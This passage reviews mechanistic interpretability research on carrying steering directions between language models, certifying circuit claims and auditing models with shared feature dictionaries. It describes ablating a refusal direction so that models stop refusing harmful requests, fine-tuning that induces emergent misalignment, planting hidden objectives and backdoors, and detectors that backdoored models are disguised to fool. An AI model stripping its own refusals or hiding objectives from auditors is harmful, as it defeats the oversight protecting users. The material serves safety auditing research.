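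Model size and family mattered little for refusal once the data for the map included relevant prompts. Llama-3.2-1B's direction recovered 101% of the effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and transfer in the opposite direction recovered 96%. Sixteen prompts of each kind were enough to recover 102% on average, although the weakest of 500 runs recovered only 44%.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the main experiments with five sampling seeds, which also set the control directions. Because the 110 pairs share 11 models, the researchers resampled whole models to calculate confidence intervals. The interval for refusal with the general map is 37% to 70%, and the one for ARC is −23% to 46%.

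### The coverage score

A map between two models can learn their correspondence only along directions in which its training prompts vary. The coverage score measures how much of a tool lies in those directions.

Let X and Y hold the two models' activity on the training prompts, with the averages subtracted. Armstrong and colleagues fitted each map by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. The solution is

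W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Suppose the models really do correspond linearly, so that Y = XA apart from noise. Substituting this into the solution gives W = SA on average, where

S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX.

A direction δ in the first model should become δA in the second, but the map turns it into δSA. The matrix S shrinks each independent direction in the training activity by s/(s + λ), where s is the amount of variation along that direction. With a lot of variation, the factor is close to 1 and the tool passes through intact. With none, it is 0. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that remains:

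c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖.

For example, let δ = (3, 4) and λ = 1. If the training activity has variation 99 along the first axis and none along the second, the map shrinks δ to (2.97, 0). Its length falls from 5 to 2.97, so the coverage c is 0.59. If A leaves vectors unchanged, the carried tool points 53 degrees away from the right direction. If extra prompts add variation of 9 along the second axis, δ becomes (2.97, 3.6), c rises to 0.93, and the angular error falls to about 3 degrees.

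In general, Armstrong and colleagues proved that the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²).

The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on how strongly A shrinks this tool compared with other directions, so two pairs of models can have the same coverage but different errors.

This explains why the map fitted only on mathematics problems failed. Such problems are roughly equally harmless, so the activity hardly varies along the refusal direction and the fit can't determine where the map should send it. The map shrinks away most of the refusal direction, and scaling the remainder back to full strength doesn't correct where it points. Coverage of the refusal direction averaged 0.46 for this map, 0.88 for the general map and 0.995 for the map fitted with the relevant prompts. Recovery was 2%, 54% and 102% respectively.

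The general set recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though it included 600 ARC questions. This is because the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the general set contained only questions.

Across all maps and pairs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Much of this correlation comes from comparing maps that the researchers deliberately gave different prompts. For refusal, with the general map alone, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs (−0.05). Coverage can be used to detect that a map lacks suitable prompts, but not to identify which two models correspond well.

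### Results that point the other way

Syed (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, and the models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Syed computed a direction for each model as the difference between its average activity before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect in three of the four models.

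Six of the twelve directions carried between models also reduced the number, by 13 to 46. But random directions of the same size now reduced it about as much, so the reduction is not evidence that the models share a direction.

Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed's result but use coverage only to explain failures in their own earlier work, where maps fitted on one domain predicted activity in other domains worse than the average did. Poor coverage might also explain Syed's result, even though the maps used the same 115 prompts that defined the directions, because coverage depends on the activity rather than the prompts. If the maps used activity only from before fine-tuning, or only from after it, that activity might hardly vary along the direction that separates the two.

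The measure of success may matter more, because almost any large disturbance could stop a model from inserting code, but few would make it politely refuse a harmless request. The carried directions may also have been larger than the models' own. Gemma's direction reduced Qwen's count by 43, compared with 38 for Qwen's own direction, and each random control was the same size as the direction it was compared with. Repeating the test with all directions scaled to the same size would show whether size explains the result.

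Agarwal (2026) carried concept directions across all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the carried directions had an effect in 71.0% of cases and the models' own directions in 68.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.14). Armstrong and colleagues report that Agarwal's transfers worked for most concepts but became worse in models below about 1.7 billion weights. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, transfers to the two smallest target models recovered 97% and 102% of the refusal effect. Poor coverage could explain why Agarwal's transfers did worse in small models, but Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate coverage for Agarwal's maps.

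### A shared direction is not a shared circuit

Armstrong and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude from the transfer of refusal that the mechanism corresponds across models. The errors of a least-squares map are uncorrelated with anything a linear formula can compute from the source. If such a formula can separate harmful from harmless requests, the errors average out within each group. The map then sends the source's average for each group to the target's average for that group, so it reproduces the difference between the two averages almost automatically. The ridge penalty and the use of new prompts make this approximate.

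The same argument would apply to a source other than a language model, such as a table of word counts, if word counts separate the two groups. The random controls show that the choice of direction matters, but not that the source has to be a model with a similar mechanism. Carrying over a refusal direction derived from word counts would test whether it does.

Transferring a correctness direction requires more of the source model, which must be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On ARC, the two smallest source models recovered between −25% and 89% of the gain, depending on the target, while all the larger ones recovered at least 86%. This is good evidence that both the source and target represent correctness along some direction, but it doesn't show how either computes the answer.

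A direction describes the residual stream at one point, and different components can produce the same activity there. In GPT-2 small, for example, a direction that represents a repeated name might look the same whichever kind of head detected the repetition. McCann's bracket networks provide more direct evidence. McCann aligned the refits as well as possible, then compared the damage from removing each of ten components. The correlations with the first network were between 0.52 and 0.69, although the networks' outputs were almost identical.

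A tool that reads a property from a model may not find what the model uses. Armstrong and colleagues describe work by Usama and Chang (2026) in which information shared by several models had little causal influence on their predictions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for detecting a property differs from the best one for changing behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues tested refusal by steering but used the correctness and sentiment tools only for reading. They did not test whether circuits or sparse autoencoder features transfer.

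### Testing for a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first having to specify that algorithm. They call this problem interpretive equivalence. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so the test creates some by changing parts of a model that lie outside its circuit for the task. Such changes should leave the algorithm intact. Each round of the test has three steps:

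1. Make a variant of each model.
2. Check whether the first model's activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the second model. The comparison allows for linear transformations, so a rotation makes no difference.
3. Do the same for the second model.

If both models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should win about half the time. The score, called congruity, is

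1 − |s/n − 1|,

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of wins for a model's own variant. In ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. Ten wins give a score of 1, 15 give 0.5 and 20 give 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on hand-programmed transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between models with the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

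Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. Because congruity is higher within a family, Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret Pythia 160M and apply the result to Pythia 2.8B.

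The hand-written programs are stronger evidence than the Pythia models because the right answer is known for them. Pythia models share their training data and much of their design, so their activity might be similar for reasons unrelated to how they handle names. The test also requires a circuit for each language model before it can make variants. If the search left out a component that matters, changing that component could change the algorithm. Congruity does not require a description of the algorithm, but it still depends on circuit searches, which are unstable.

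Comparing networks retrained with the same data and design would help to separate these possibilities. Sun and Toneva could apply the test to retrained versions of the group-composition networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied. The score would show whether networks that learn different representations count as having different interpretations under congruity.

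## What an audit can claim about one model and about many

How much the instability of circuits and features matters to a mechanistic audit depends on what the auditor claims. Sun and Toneva suggest interpreting Pythia 160M and applying the result to Pythia 2.8B. An auditor who did this would save a lot of work, but would be making a claim about a model when nobody had examined its internals.

### Three claims

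- A single-model claim is that this model uses mechanism M on these inputs. For example, three particular heads in OpenAI's GPT-2 small copy the name in sentences about Mary and John.
- A procedure claim is that a given search finds M in any model of a stated kind. For example, ranking heads by their attention to the previous token finds a previous-token head in every refit of Pythia 14M.
- A catalogue claim is that a fixed list of mechanisms covers all models. The periodic table of visual features that Olah and colleagues imagined would be such a list.

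A claim about one model's deployed weights doesn't depend on finding the same mechanism in other training runs. The copying heads in GPT-2 small would still copy names there even if no other network had such heads. But new inputs, a different search, or a rival explanation that fits equally well could still undermine the claim. The claim also stops applying when the developer retrains the model, because the mechanism may then be in other heads or missing altogether.

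A procedure claim can still hold if the heads are in different positions after retraining, because rerunning the search can find them. It fails if a retrained model has no such heads, or if the search returns heads that fit the description but do something else.

A catalogue claim is the hardest to support, because a single mechanism missing from the list refutes it. Group composition is close to the best case for such a claim, because mathematicians can list every irreducible representation of a finite group in advance. Even there, researchers still disagree about whether networks use representations or cosets.

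| What varies | Single-model claim | Procedure claim | Catalogue claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the study | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Sampling seed or search settings | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| Tool seed, if M is a learned feature | At risk | At risk | At risk |
| A refit has M in other components | Safe until retraining | Safe | Safe |
| A refit lacks M | Safe until retraining | Fails | Safe if the list includes what replaced M |

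### The minimum cost of a claim

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs. In its framework, an experimenter intervenes on a network, records the outcome, and repeats this until the evidence is strong enough. A certificate of level α is a rule for when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability of ever asserting it is at most α, however long the experiment runs.

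The cost depends on the information distance, D*, from the network's real mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false. "Nearest" here means hardest to tell apart by experiment. The formula is

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here θ is the real mechanism, θ′ is any mechanism that falsifies the claim, and wₐ is the share of trials that use intervention a. Pₐ is the distribution of outcomes for that intervention. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount one trial adds to the log odds of θ over θ′. The experimenter chooses the interventions that best separate θ from the θ′ that is hardest to distinguish from it.

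If the certificate is sure to assert a true claim eventually, the average number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D*.

For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, this is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 interventions. Roughly, the experimenter needs odds of 20 to 1, whose natural logarithm is about 3, and each intervention adds 0.01 to that logarithm. He and colleagues proved that an adaptive experiment can approach this minimum as α becomes small, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

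If D* is zero, no amount of data is enough. For example, no number of runs on ordinary inputs could show whether the XOR network's output unit computed "not P" or "Q and not P".

He and colleagues built two systems that input-output tests cannot tell apart at one particular delay. One is a network of four noisy units that feed back into one another, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only one way. At that delay, both give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input. They differ in integrated information, a measure of how far a system's parts work as a whole, which one theory identifies with consciousness. The network has 0.28 bits and the chain has zero. Recording one internal unit can tell them apart, giving odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

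### Why close calls cost more

For circuits, He and colleagues patched a set of heads at the last word, replacing their outputs with those from a donor sentence in which the other name is repeated. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the donor sentence's answer. A typical claim is that patching some set of at most k heads succeeds at a rate above a threshold τ, such as 90%.

Suppose the best set succeeds 94% of the time. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim is one in which this set succeeds exactly 90% of the time, so

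D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102,

and the minimum cost is 293 interventions. For a small gap Δ between the success rate and the threshold, D* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)). Halving the gap divides D* by four and multiplies the cost by four. Opinion polls work the same way, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many respondents.

Simulated audits of a small recurrent network, whose exact success rates the researchers had computed, followed this rule.

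| Best success rate | Gap to 90% | Minimum interventions | Median used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 4 points | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 2 points | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 1 point | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 0.5 points | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The certificate in these audits works like a series of bets. A bet that a set's success rate is 95% rather than 90% starts with a stake of 1. Each success multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. If the true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is 94%, the stake grows in the long run.

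He and colleagues place several such bets on every candidate set and stop when the weighted average reaches 20. Averaging suits a claim that only one set has to satisfy. Multiplying the evidence from all the sets is also valid, but in GPT-2 models this took 5 to 143 times as many interventions.

The more common practice is to test many sets on one batch of prompts and report the best score. Some sets score well by luck, and choosing the best one favours them. This method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and still 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificate produced none of these false claims in 3,600 audits of the same models.

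### Two heads or three

He and colleagues also applied the test to five versions of GPT-2 small that Stanford researchers had trained with the same recipe but different seeds. All five choose the correct name at least 98.9% of the time.

| Training seed | Best pair of heads | Success rate | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% | Median interventions to certify at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
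| 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 528 |
| 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 43,756 |
| 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 391 |
| 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 72,728 |
| 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 656 |

At the 90% threshold, all five refits need two heads, and in each refit only one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. At 95%, three refits still need two heads and the other two need three. The size of the circuit therefore looks universal at the 90% threshold but run-specific at 95%.

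Circuit size is a whole number, so it jumps when a success rate crosses the threshold, which can happen within a single training run. He and colleagues followed the refit with seed 21 through the second half of its training, and the success rate of its best pair of heads went from 95.8% to 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and then 96.3%. At the 95% threshold, the circuit went from two heads to three and back to two. All of these scores are higher than those of the two weakest refits, 90.5% and 90.7%, so the training seed probably matters too, though one run is limited evidence of how much scores drift.

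Each of the best pairs also has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, although the success rates don't show what the heads do. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which is not a refit of these models, needs three heads to reach 90%. All three belong to the group that steers the copying heads away from the repeated name. The copying heads are not among them, because this test changes which name is repeated and the steering heads carry that information.

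Thirty small recurrent networks varied more. They learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

### Audits with a predicted cost

In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers already had the exact answers. They then audited seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, without such answers. The tasks were the name task, recalling a country's capital, and a simple multiple-choice question. The audit had five steps:

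1. Search for promising sets of heads, using 256 pairs of prompts.
2. Estimate their success rates on several thousand more pairs.
3. Record the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted cost in a file.
4. Test each claim on fresh prompts until the evidence reaches 20 or the budget runs out.
5. Check each certified set on another 5,000 to 20,000 pairs.

Of the 223 audited claims, 220 received certificates, each requiring between 32 and 45,329 interventions. Every certified set exceeded its threshold in the final check. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, so an auditor could estimate before starting how many such a claim would need.

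All three failures occurred in the smallest model, at a threshold of 98%. The sets the audit tested most had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10%, and 200,000 interventions were too few to distinguish these rates from 98%. A true rate of 98.04% would require more than 700,000 interventions, according to the approximate formula.

The 220 certificates are less impressive as a finding about language models than they sound, because the researchers registered only claims that already looked true in the pilot. The claims also overlap, since a set that exceeds 95% also exceeds 90%. The result does show that the method can confirm such claims in real models with a predictable amount of effort.

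Showing that no smaller circuit exists takes many more interventions, because the auditor has to rule out every smaller set of heads. At the 90% threshold, ruling out all single heads took 672 to 2,560 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000. These tests established the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. In the Qwen2.5 family, recalling capitals takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-weight model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-weight models, so the circuit size does not steadily rise or fall with model size.

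He and colleagues also tested refusal, using directions computed the same way as those Armstrong and colleagues carried between models. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, they needed 120 to 200 interventions to certify that, with some direction removed, the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before.

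The same search worked in two model families, Qwen2.5 and Granite 3.1, which is also evidence for a procedure claim. It did not fully work in the two SmolLM2 models, where the researchers certified that no candidate direction makes the model refuse half of harmless requests. Those models refuse only 6% and 48% of harmful requests to begin with, so the procedure claim might hold only for models that reliably refuse.

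### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate that some set of at most three heads is enough doesn't rule out other sets that work equally well. Even if an exhaustive search shows that only one set works, researchers can still disagree about what its heads compute, as they did about the Clock and the Pizza.

The certificate covers only the distribution of prompts that the audit used. For the name task, the researchers filled 12 templates with 149 names, 16 places and 16 objects. None of the certificates covers the sentences that Nainani and colleagues studied, in which both names appear twice.

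A high average can also hide failures within the tested distribution. If a set succeeds 94% of the time over 12 equally common templates, it could succeed every time on 11 of them and fail 72% of the time on the twelfth. An auditor concerned about one type of prompt needs a separate certificate for it.

The type of intervention also limits the claim. Replacing heads at the last word shows that they can change the answer, but not that the model needs them to answer. He et al. conclude that refusals "depend on one direction", but their certificate shows only that removing the direction is enough to stop most refusals. Removing other directions might also be enough. They scored an answer as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so an incoherent answer without such a phrase would also count as a success.

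A certificate applies only to the model that the auditor ran. He and colleagues stored each weight of the largest model in four bits to save memory, and they say their audit covers the model in this form. A developer who deployed the full-precision version would need to repeat the test or show that the two versions behave alike.

### How many refits are enough

The same reasoning gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about refits, except that each trial is now a whole training run. Suppose all refits contain mechanism M, and an auditor wants to show that more than 90% do. Then D* is log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, and the minimum number of refits is 3.0/0.105, or about 28.4, so the auditor would need 29 refits, all containing M.

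If mechanism M appears in all n refits examined, the auditor can be 95% confident that the proportion of all possible refits containing M is at least 0.05 to the power 1/n.

| Refits tested, all containing M | Lower limit on the share with M |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 50 | 94% |

Five GPT-2 refits that all need two heads show only that such refits are probably in the majority. If all ten training seeds for a model size in *PolyPythias* gave the same result, the lower limit on their share would be 74%. Testing more prompts on the same refits makes each result more certain but doesn't raise these limits.

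Few developers would train a large model 29 times for an audit. Even if one did, the result might not apply to the next version, which would probably differ in its data and design as well as its seed. For deployed models, repeating a single-model audit after each release is usually cheaper.

### A dictionary shared by several models

Repeating an audit would take less work if the auditor could reuse the labels on a model's features. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tried to make this possible by training one sparse dictionary on a panel of four models. An encoder reads the models' activity on the same text and produces one list of active features, chosen from 65,536. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activity from the list. Because the models share these features, researchers describe each one only once.

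To add a new model, the auditor runs it and the panel on the same text and fits only a linear decoder for the new model. If z is the list of active features and h is the new model's activity, the decoder is a matrix D chosen to bring Dz as close to h as possible. The residual, h − Dz, is the part of h that the shared features don't explain. The auditor then trains a second sparse autoencoder on the residual to look for features specific to the new model.

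Wu and Che used models from five developers, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and trained two dictionaries, one without Mistral and the other without Qwen. The shared features explained 47% to 69% of the variance in the activity of the models included in training, but only 41% in the held-out Mistral and 27% in the held-out Qwen.

These figures are evidence against a catalogue claim, at least for this dictionary, because it left most of the variance in each new model unexplained. Some of the shortfall comes from the dictionary's own limits, since it explained only 47% of Qwen's variance even when Qwen was in the panel.

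For the same reason, the residual may include more than what is unique to a model. Wu and Che say that, by construction, the panel does not cover the residual's features. But the panel models have large residuals too, so some of these features could be shared ones that the dictionary missed. Training a residual dictionary for a panel model would show how much of the residual is shared.

The text used to fit the decoder matters too, as with Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score. If a shared feature is rarely active in that text, the fit can't determine how the new model represents it, and the feature may end up in the residual.

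### Finding planted objectives

To test whether the residual helps an auditor, Wu and Che gave both left-out models three hidden objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse; defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles; and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They planted each objective with a small set of added weights (a LoRA). They trained a residual dictionary on conversations with the altered model and ranked its features by how much more active they were in conversations where the objective showed than in control conversations.

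The top feature matched the planted objective in all six runs, three on Mistral models and three on Qwen models. In Mistral, the best matching feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked 12th, and the best from a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on two models together, ranked ninth. The researchers did not run these comparisons on Qwen.

Steering against the six highest-ranked residual features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none, for all three objectives in both models. Wu and Che caution that steering can make answers generic, and a generic answer would also count as success. The control answers never showed the objective, even before steering, so their score of zero doesn't show that steering left them intact.

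Researchers know the right answer when they plant an objective, but a planted objective may be easier to find than a real hidden one. Each planted objective was absent from the panel, came from a small addition to a finished model, and appeared openly in the conversations the auditors examined. An objective that developed during ordinary training might involve many shared features, or might not show in any conversation the auditor thought to try. If every panel model had the same objective, the method would treat it as normal. Wu and Che acknowledge this limitation and describe their test as a synthetic benchmark.

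Wu and Che also found features in Qwen's residual that nobody had planted, including features for restricting rights during emergencies and suspending media during unrest. Steering against them reduced the share of social-issue answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%, with almost no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. The other four models all had Western developers, and Wu and Che note that these features might have been in the shared dictionary if the panel had included models more closely related to Qwen. The finding is therefore about how Qwen differs from those four models on these prompts.

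### Comparing an input with trusted ones

An auditor may only need to know whether a model is handling a particular input in an unusual way. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start from a small set of trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's error changes on the trusted inputs and on the new input. For the new input, they measure error against the model's original answer. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably relies on the same weights for both. A weak correlation suggests that the model uses a different mechanism for the new input.

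Tests of the method mainly used backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. On image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it scored a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. It also worked on models whose activity had been disguised to fool other detectors.

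This method supports claims about one model, one input at a time. It doesn't require refits to agree, because the altered networks are all close copies of one trained model. After retraining, the auditor can keep the trusted set but must recompute the correlations. The trusted set defines what is normal, so the method could miss a harmful mechanism that also operates on the trusted inputs.

### Reporting standards

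An outsider would find the evidence from these methods hard to check without knowing how the researchers chose the prompts, thresholds and candidate circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for a shared system for checking such work. Its opening example is the dispute over whether networks trained on group composition use representations or cosets. The papers on each side had passed peer review, but a third paper later concluded that each was partly right and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare.

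Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms after a paper appears. The most useful practices would develop into guidelines, and another system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. They deliberately don't set detailed rules, and warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour. They do give examples of good practice, such as testing explanations on altered inputs, reporting negative cases, and running the same method on random networks to check that it fails there.

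A specific rule is easier to enforce but harder to justify. For example, Méloux et al. proposed a stability threshold of 0.8 for circuits, but a circuit can meet it without being the only explanation. He et al. suggest that auditors register each claim and its budget before the test, as researchers do for clinical trials. This would stop an auditor from choosing a threshold after seeing the scores, a choice that could determine whether the five GPT-2 refits appear to agree.

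A report of a single-model claim should give the exact version of the weights, the distribution of prompts, the intervention and the threshold. For a procedure claim, it should also give the number of models tried, including those in which the search failed. For a catalogue claim, it should state which models the list came from and how much of a new model's activity the list leaves unexplained.

Mahale's circuits for one task in one model usually led to different compliance statements. If regulators accepted mechanistic evidence and required only an explanation of the model's behaviour, a company could choose which statement to submit. To prevent this, regulators could fix the method and the prompts in advance, or require the company to report how much the explanation changes with other reasonable methods and prompts.
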